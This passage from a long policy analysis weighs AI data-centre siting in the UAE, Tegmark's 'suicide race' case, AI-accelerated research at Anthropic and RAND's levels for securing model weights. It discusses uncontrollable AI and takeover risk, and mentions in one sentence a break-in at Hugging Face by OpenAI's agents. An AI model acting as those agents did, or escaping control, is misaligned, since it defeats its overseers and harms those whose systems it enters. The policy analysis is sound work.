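Conditions add expense and delay. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance had made its costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. Emirati officials resented being classed with Yemen and Pakistan for export purposes, and one complained of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". A senior Microsoft representative said Huawei was exploiting American delays "to the extreme". Transformer, a news site that covers AI, warned in late 2024 that refusing chips altogether might push Arab countries closer to China and slow American AI.

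But the UAE accepted the conditions. To get its first large shipments, G42 scrapped Chinese equipment that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it was already old. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the Huawei hardware being removed. The Emiratis said they were willing to do this because American technology was better, which suggests that Washington can ask for a lot as long as that remains true. One G42 executive supported letting the United States keep each new generation of chips to itself for perhaps six months.

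These were private conversations with American visitors whom the Emiratis wanted to impress, and the UAE government had paid some of the visitors' travel costs. Still, the officials' complaints were specific. They wanted to know how to earn a better status, and they wanted the requirements to stay the same from one administration to the next. They welcomed the validated end user programme for that reason, while the G42 executive wanted uniform requirements for companies worldwide.

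They didn't get that stability, because Washington has repeatedly changed its terms since January 2025. A government can plan around strict conditions more easily than around conditions that change every few months.

### Do conditions last?

Brookings worries that today's investments will create dependencies that are hard or impossible to reverse. It cautiously compares this danger to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. If training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might have to make new security commitments to defend them. A host country could then ask Washington to relax its terms, and Washington would find it hard to refuse.

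Advocates of safeguards can answer that clusters need new chips every few years. A host that breaks its promises keeps the chips it has, but without new ones its clusters soon fall behind. The United States can therefore enforce conditions long after the buildings are finished, provided that American chips remain the best and that the government is willing to withhold them.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on that willingness. The United States lifted the licence requirement for G42 about eight months after approving the company's first large purchase, and before Stargate UAE was known to have started service. The Trump administration did so largely to reward the UAE for its help in the war with Iran, not because the UAE had threatened a cluster that Americans depended on. Safeguards can therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, well before a host has any leverage over the United States.

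Conditions that a host must meet before the chips arrive are less exposed to this. G42 removed its Huawei equipment while it was waiting for American approval, and putting it back would take money and time. Promises about future conduct, such as whom G42 will serve or what it will run, depend on continued American attention. Brookings expects to finish its series around May 2027, a month after G42's current status expires. By then the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will probably be running.

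## The case against seeking a democratic lead at all

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Sacks disagree about where the largest clusters should go, but all three want the United States to lead in AI, alone or with its allies. Their critics reject that aim. Some think nobody can control the most powerful systems, so building one first brings no advantage. Others think that talk of a race helps to create one, or that the United States is too unreliable to lead a coalition of democracies.

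### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, whose research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works on AI safety, replied to Amodei's entente essay in October 2024, the month it appeared. His argument, in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, has four steps.

1. If democracies scale up quickly in order to win, China will almost certainly do the same.
2. Two rivals in a close race will cut corners on safety.
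3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the race will probably produce a system that nobody controls.
4. Such a system would take power from its builders along with everyone else.

The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI that nobody can control. By this argument, a lead is worth having only once somebody has solved the problem of control.

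The argument depends mostly on its third step. Tegmark argues that most safety work on language models trains them not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to have harmful goals. Researchers cannot yet properly measure, or even define, a model's goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and thought research on controlling such combinations was still primitive. He compares AGI with nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year, whereas no developer can offer a figure like that for AGI.

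Tegmark challenged his readers to produce a plan for controlling AGI, and several pointed to existing plans. He told one reader that the plan they cited contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. The reader thought such proofs were unachievable and that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough. This objection to Tegmark's more confident wording is fair, because the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that control will fail. But even a one-in-five chance of failure would support his argument. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports his view that control is unreliable, although it was far from the takeover he fears.

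### Tool AI instead

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that their products met them. AGI would stay off the market until somebody showed that it was controllable, and the standards would cover its development too.

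He thinks this could begin without a treaty. Neither the Chinese Communist Party nor the American government has an interest in letting one of its own companies build something that would overthrow it. Each could therefore restrain its companies out of self-interest, and the two could then press the rest of the world to follow.

Several readers objected that if Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, his rule to "build only tool AI" means little more than "build AI safely". The category is clear for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but much less clear for a general assistant or an agent that writes software. One reader doubted that OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model in 2024, could have met the standard. If that reader is right, Tegmark's rule would probably stop much of the AI that companies already sell, not just superintelligence.

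Enforcement is also a problem. A government could apply strict standards to consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces, so each side would still need some way to check on the other. Another reader expected better algorithms and hardware to make dangerous training runs possible in small data centres, and eventually on home computers. A ban that begins with a few giant clusters would then need increasingly intrusive surveillance.

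### Does a lead buy time?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that people could lose control of AI. Their best reply is that this risk is a reason to be ahead, because a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. Tegmark has since described a growing split among people concerned with AI safety, with one camp believing that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should be the one to build it.

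As one commenter on *The Hopium Wars* pointed out, racing can be rational even when disaster is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that American leaders value AGI under American control at 100, AGI under Chinese control at 20 and loss of control at 0. Assume also that China will race whatever the United States does, that each side is equally likely to win, and that a race ends in loss of control nine times out of ten.

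- Racing is worth 6 to the United States, a tenth of the average of 100 and 20.
- Staying out is worth 2 if China, racing alone, runs the same nine-in-ten risk.
- Staying out is worth 8 if China takes more care without a competitor and its risk falls to six in ten.
- A lead large enough to make an American victory certain, and to cut the risk to seven in ten, is worth 30.
- If both countries hold back, and American leaders value a world with only controllable AI at 80, restraint is worth more than any of these.

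Tegmark in effect treats the risk as so close to certain that any option involving AGI is worth almost nothing. The entente side thinks time and care can reduce the risk substantially, and doubts that China will hold back. Neither side can currently prove its estimate.

The two sides also weigh dictatorship differently. Another reader put the disagreement as a product of two probabilities:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control of AI) × P(permanent dictatorship, if they do)

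Someone who thinks people have almost no chance of keeping control of superintelligence will worry little about a Chinese dictatorship building it, because the Chinese government wouldn't control it either. Amodei thinks people have a good chance of keeping control, so he cares a great deal about who they are.

The reply that a lead provides time depends on the leader using that time. Amodei's later call for a slower pace brings him closer to Tegmark on this point. But it is doubtful that a government that had spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars getting ahead would stop when its safety researchers asked.

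### Does talk of a race create one?

One critic of Aschenbrenner argues that his essays help to bring about the dangerous world they claim only to describe. The critic relies on securitisation theory, a school of international relations that studies how an issue becomes a matter of security. According to this theory, this happens only when somebody with authority presents the issue as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts that it is one, however large the danger is. Measures that would normally be unthinkable then become acceptable. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its pollution kills ten people a year across the border, but bombing a launch site becomes a serious option after a missile kills five.

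The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone hole. He found two competing ways of describing such threats, one concerned with humanity's survival and the other with the nation's. Where the great powers put the nation first, they failed to act together. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

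Aschenbrenner's critic concludes that AI should be described as a threat to all of humanity, and that Aschenbrenner instead promotes describing it as a matter of national security. By the critic's count, his essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. The critic also argues that Aschenbrenner's own forecasts count against his approach. If AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner expects, it may arrive soon only if a government treats it as a national emergency, so persuading governments to do that would shorten the time available for making it safe. Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. If rival governments believed this, they would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building it.

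The critic also doubts that the leading country would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. The United States carried on with the Manhattan Project after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

The hopeful half of this argument is weaker. Sears counted the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation as at least partial successes in getting governments to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. But Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no such attempt has succeeded so far for nuclear weapons or climate change. The ozone hole was also an easier problem, because industry could replace the chemicals at moderate cost and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them.

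Evidence about China could help show whether Aschenbrenner was describing a race or encouraging one. If the race exists anyway, the pace of Chinese work on the most capable models should not depend on what Americans say or do. If American talk drives the race, Chinese spending should rise sharply after American announcements and export controls, Chinese officials should cite them when asking for money, and Chinese laboratories should slow down when American ones do.

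The evidence so far is mixed. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before Washington restricted AI chips, so Americans did not invent the rivalry. But the plan covered science and industry in general and does not show that Beijing was trying to build superintelligence. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did. If that is right, their pace depends partly on the United States. The hostile Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence either way, because he only proposed a slowdown. An actual American slowdown, long and visible enough for Beijing to respond, would be a much better test.

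The competition for the Gulf looks like a race that Americans talked themselves into, because Sacks's warnings about Huawei greatly overstated what China could then supply.

### Is democracy the right test?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs as a reply to Amodei's January 2026 essay, objects to sorting countries into democracies and autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and notes that Amodei says the Chinese are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Foreigners, it argues, should ask whether a state is aggressive. By that test, it considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland.

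The magazine also says the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. It faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. It calls for the United States to work with China and the United Nations on common rules.

A government's treatment of its own citizens is indeed a poor guide to its conduct abroad. Democracies have rarely fought one another, but they have often fought autocracies, so China has little reason to feel safe facing a coalition of them. The magazine is less convincing when it calls the Chinese threat baseless, because it does not mention Taiwan, a democracy that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

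Aggression is also a difficult test to apply to clusters that may stand for decades, because a new leader can change a country's foreign policy much faster than its constitution. And a host can misuse a cluster without attacking another country, by using it against its own population or breaking its agreement with the owner. Courts and elections are relevant to both dangers.

### Can the United States lead the coalition?

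American courts, elections and legislators may no longer provide those checks. V-Dem's main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, its level in 1965. In one year the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. Viktor Orbán took about four years to cause a decline of that size in Hungary.

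The score for Congress's checks on the president fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The decline matters for AI because the executive branch decides most questions about chip exports, and its agencies would be among the first to use AI for surveillance or war. Amodei fears that AI will help elected governments get around such checks, but in the United States they were weakening before AI had much influence.

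Freedom House found a much smaller decline, of 3 points to 81 out of 100, although no other country it rates Free fell further in 2025. The score is the lowest for the United States since the 100-point scale began in 2002 and is level with South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). The two results are compatible because Freedom House adds up points for many separate rights, most of which Americans still have, whereas V-Dem's index gives more weight to the limits on presidential power that have weakened most. The decline also predates Trump. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* describes a steady fall since 2005.

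Supporters of the coalition can reply that a badly governed democracy still constrains its rulers in ways that no Gulf monarchy does. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States full marks for the fairness of its presidential and congressional elections. Courts upheld many of the hundreds of challenges to Trump's measures in 2025, and one court permanently blocked his order that voters prove their citizenship, though the government appealed. Americans know what Trump earned from World Liberty Financial because the law requires him to disclose it, and an opposition politician could question an official about the deal in public. Emiratis have neither of these ways to learn about their royal family's finances.

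These checks are slow and incomplete. The Supreme Court often let Trump's measures stand while the cases continued. When it ruled against his emergency tariffs, he imposed a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different law. But voters used the most important check in the November 2026 midterms, when the opposition won both houses of Congress. Nord and colleagues had called those midterms decisive because their index reassesses elections only in the years when they take place. The result is good evidence that Americans can still remove the people who govern them, though neither organisation's scores reflect it yet.

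Elections give the coalition's supporters a good answer to the charge that the United States is no better than an autocracy, but not to the charge that it is an unreliable partner. Canadians and Finns do not vote in American elections, and a new majority can abandon a good agreement as easily as it can correct a bad policy. Trump's threat to stop a data centre in Finland did not depend on any loss of democracy in the United States.

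### Carney's middle powers

In response to this unreliability, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, wants middle powers to combine and share the cost of depending less on the great powers. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, told the World Economic Forum that the world order was going through "a rupture, not a transition", in which great powers use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He argued that a middle power that bargains alone with a dominant one has to accept what it is offered.

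Carney said Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Unlike Amodei's coalition, his is therefore meant to protect its members from American as well as Chinese pressure.

Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, treats this argument as a call for digital sovereignty, which would put Canada's AI beyond the reach of the American government and technology companies. One reason for concern is the American sanctions on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court. American sanctions generally forbid American companies from serving the people they target, so if a Canadian institution runs on American cloud services, Washington could decide who may use them.

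Middle powers can build and operate their own data centres, but they can't quickly replace Nvidia, and American export law applies to its chips anywhere in the world. They would therefore be only partly independent for years. Partial independence could still benefit them considerably, because Washington can block the next shipment of chips more easily than it can shut down a cluster that a Canadian company runs under Canadian law.

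Carney does not generally require partners to be democracies. In the same speech, he announced new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar and described different coalitions for different issues, with closer ties where countries share values.

### Where the critics would build

Two of the main arguments for building in the Gulf, that China will fill the gap and that a cluster must open a year sooner, depend on there being a race. Rejecting the race doesn't make Abu Dhabi a good site, either. Tegmark wants Washington and Beijing to stop companies from escaping safety standards by moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments. He would presumably accept a data centre in the Gulf that served controllable AI under proper standards, but not an AGI cluster there or in Texas. His pause would also be easier to enforce if few countries hosted large clusters, because each new host's government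 would have to agree to it.

Aschenbrenner's critic would still restrict the spread of model weights and improve cybersecurity, but as ordinary policy rather than as part of a struggle for supremacy. That leads to something like Brookings' approach, which weighs each site and workload on its merits and could favour or exclude a particular Gulf project. Judging states by their aggression would not clearly help the Gulf either, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE both took part in bombing Yemen after 2015.

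Carney's reasoning favours sites in Canada and other democracies, preferably with local owners and operators, because an American company running a cluster in Ontario must still obey Washington. The UAE could use this reasoning too, since it is also a middle power that depends on American chips, and Carney called his path open to any country willing to take it. That explains why Abu Dhabi would want a large cluster under its own control, but it gives Americans and Canadians no reason to build theirs in the UAE.

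## How much would a lead in AI decide, and how long would it last?

Amodei wants democracies to win the AI race and Tegmark wants them to abandon it, but it is uncertain how much a lead would be worth. The security case for keeping clusters out of the Gulf assumes it would be worth a great deal. That assumption combines three claims: AI confers great military and economic power, a country can turn a short lead into a lasting one, and computing capacity is what keeps the leader ahead.

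### Powerful or decisive?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI to drive economic growth, create new military capabilities and speed up science. They also think that automated industry and surveillance could free autocrats from old constraints by making them less dependent on skilled workers who might demand political rights. These claims are plausible, but they are largely assumed, and there is little direct evidence of how much a country's strength increases with better AI.

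A decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over rivals, requires much more than great power. The United States has long had a far larger economy than Russia but can't dictate to it, because Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI lead would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it overcame that country's deterrent or made it irrelevant.

AI may also improve unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve AI itself, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Models could become excellent at writing efficient code, which a computer can check immediately, but remain mediocre at running a shipyard. The leading country would then have much better software but only a moderately stronger navy. Hacking is the most likely exception to this limited military gain, because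 it requires little besides software and attackers can usually tell whether it worked.

### How AI could speed up its own development

A short lead could become a lasting one if AI does much of the work of improving AI. A company uses its best model to write code and run experiments, which lead to better training methods. Those methods produce a better model from the same chips, and that model does more of the next round of research. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

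The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for anything from a little help with coding to full automation. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Progress keeps accelerating without additional staff or chips only if

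(effect of efficiency on research) + (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Here "efficiency" means how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability, and "research" means the rate at which efficiency improves. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how past discoveries help or hinder new ones. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1. AI adds the product of the other two terms.

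Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4, that 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability produces 1 per cent more research. The total is 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, so a burst of progress fades. If models become better researchers, so that 1 per cent more capability produces 1.4 per cent more research, the total is 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 and progress accelerates.

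Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of model capability to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at the lower rate and four times at the higher one. They add that the gain per point has been rising lately, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

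Even then, the acceleration might not last. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. Shortages of data, of chips for experiments, or of people with good judgement about what to try could also slow progress. Two of the economists work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In a METR note on the paper (2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and said they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

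### What Anthropic's own data suggest

Anthropic has published the most information about this process. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero to five. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

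The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If 26 per cent of a project's working time vanished and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem, as human code review has become its new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. A confidential version was worded less certainly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators.

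METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

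This is the best outside evidence so far, but readers can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) notes that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the result may overstate the improvement in messier work. Employees reported much larger gains in informal polls, saying that Anthropic's latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

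On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement replaces the August one, but it is partly a forecast and comes from a company about to sell shares.

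One doubling doesn't show that another will follow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Runaway progress is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it has begun.

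### How quickly others catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The gap between these open-weight models and the best closed models gives a good idea of how long an advantage stays exclusive. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

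Amodei's estimate for China is somewhat longer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote on 30 November that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has a stake in the contest, but these figures don't obviously help his case, since a larger lead would leave more room for the slower pace he wants.

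The gap looks smaller in ordinary conversation than in harder work. In a ranking based on users' votes, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and Alibaba's scored 1,449, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). As in chess ratings, a 54-point difference means users would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58 per cent of the time. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that includes programming and office tasks, the two best closed models scored 53 in September, while the third-best open model scored 42.

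Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. METR's report covers three models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. If AI-driven research is what matters, the relevant comparison is between these private models.

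### Does compute sustain the lead?

The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, while China hosted 14 per cent. They estimate that China's output of AI chips was only 1 to 4 per cent of America's that year.

A simple calculation shows why such a large advantage in chips might produce a lead of only about a year. The American share is 5.4 times the Chinese one. Better methods meanwhile reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, one has it falling threefold each year for the main stage of training, and another tenfold for the whole process. If China had the same methods, it could match today's American models after

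log(5.4) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.5 years, or log(5.4) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.7 years.

This assumes that the ratio of chips stays the same and that both countries divide their chips among companies and tasks in the same way. The range is close to Amodei's six to twelve months. Learning from American models could shorten the delay, and secrecy about American methods could lengthen it.

Compute matters for research as well as for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final runs. A rival with enough chips to run a stolen model might still have too few to improve it quickly. But METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster than before, so chips alone don't determine who is ahead.

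Chips can be a result of a lead in AI as well as a cause. A company with better models earns more, buys more chips and uses them to build still better models. A host country that seized one of the company's many sites would slow this cycle but would not take the lead.

### Why a short lag cuts both ways

Suppose first that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled once and then stays constant. A rival six months behind is always a year behind, measured at the old pace. Within six months, its models can do whatever the leader's do now. The lead is valuable for business and some military uses, but the leader has only a short time to use it before rivals have similar tools. A short lag therefore weakens the case for treating the location of every large cluster as a question of national survival.

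Now suppose the pace of progress keeps doubling every six months. Today, the rival's six-month lag equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. A year from now, the same lag would equal nearly three years of progress at that pace. Reaching a given level half a year earlier could then give the leader abilities that rivals can't counter.

In this second case, a short lag strengthens the argument for protection, because several competitors are close enough for a single theft to change their ranking. It also means that a developer that waits as a precaution gives up a larger share of its lead. Anthropic now keeps each newly trained frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead.

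### A stolen model and 70,000 chips

If a rival obtained a copy of today's best model and controlled 70,000 advanced chips in a foreign data centre, about as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need, the leading company would still have the model and ten times as many chips.

If AI progress is steady, the rival gains most in the first month. It can run the model without the developer's restrictions, for hacking, intelligence analysis or weapons design. Targets that have not yet fixed their security flaws are in danger.

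After a year, that advantage is mostly gone. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, anyone can by then download a model as good as the stolen one, and the leader has made another year of progress. The rival keeps whatever it stole from other people's networks and what its engineers learned. It also keeps the chips, which can run newer open models, so the hosted hardware may be worth more than the weights.

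If progress is runaway, the first month after the theft might look uneventful, because the rival has acquired automated researchers but may lack the training code, the data and the people who know how to use them. Its progress over the following year depends on what limits research. If experiments need many chips, the leader's tenfold advantage in chips widens its lead, and the theft leaves the rival in second place. If good ideas matter more, the rival could stay close behind, and nobody gains a decisive advantage. In either case, the rival may move well ahead of countries that stole nothing, and it has a strong incentive to skip safety checks.

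It also matters who the rival is. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so a stolen model is worth more to China, which has experienced laboratories, than to the UAE. Full automation would reduce that difference, because expertise would matter less and chips would matter more.

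## Can model weights be protected on a host state's territory?

A thief who copies today's best model gains a substantial advantage for a month, and perhaps for much longer. Whether this should keep clusters out of the Gulf depends on how much more likely theft is in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. Most published work on the security of model weights focuses on the total risk of theft, which is high even in the United States, rather than on how much a foreign host adds to it.

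### What a copy is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A rival who steals the weights can use the model without the developer seeing what it is doing. The rival needs only the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

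Running a single copy of a stolen model takes little hardware. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips. Running it for millions of people, or as thousands of automated researchers, takes a large cluster, which few thieves have.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the know-how behind a model as a separate asset from its weights. Someone who steals only the weights misses later updates and most of that know-how, although the weights reveal some of it.

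Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give it away in a conversation. But a foreign site doesn't necessarily increase this risk, because if the site only serves customers, the know-how can stay in California with the researchers.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, working as before. The developer can therefore learn of the theft only indirectly, from access records, unusual network traffic, an informer or a suspiciously good rival product.

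### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to an armed break-in. The experts then estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes.

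| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
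| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

RAND's main advice is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and assume that some attackers will be insiders. The first step conflicts with running an AI business worldwide, because every site that runs a model needs a copy. Each new inference site therefore adds risk, including one built in Ohio.

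The ratings are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

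### Where developers stand in 2026

Estimates put the leading developers well short of SL5. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, an industry effort, thought most of them were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A more recent newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Anthropic has similarly said that its own standard for its more dangerous models protects against most attackers but not against state programmes that specifically target the company.

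If these estimates are right, a developer can probably resist criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Outsiders can't check the estimates, since companies have good reason to keep the details secret. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, is redacted, partly so that attackers don't learn too much about the company's current protections.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Under the draft, the most sensitive weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single facility.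 An enclave has no internet connection and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed.

Such a design suits a laboratory whose models do research internally, the draft's main intended use, but not a data centre that serves the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for running finished models and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than RAND's verdict two years earlier, but the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and strict limits on who can enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. SL5 may therefore be achievable for a small government site but not for Stargate UAE, if that campus is to serve half the world's population, as Al Otaiba has suggested.

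Others want to test advanced security measures by building them. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for a small secure inference site to find out whether the measures are feasible and what they cost. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, the highest.

The US government could require a foreign host to meet a particular level of security, but it would first need a standard to refer to. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that general standards rarely, except at classified sites, require enough protection against eavesdropping on the signals equipment gives off.

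Work on a standard has begun. By early August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had published a first draft of an analysis of AI data-centre security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a separate SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from the government's AI centre. These are still drafts and proposals, but the first halls in Abu Dhabi are nearly finished.

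### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in early 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. Both cases suggest that giving copies to partners is risky in any country.

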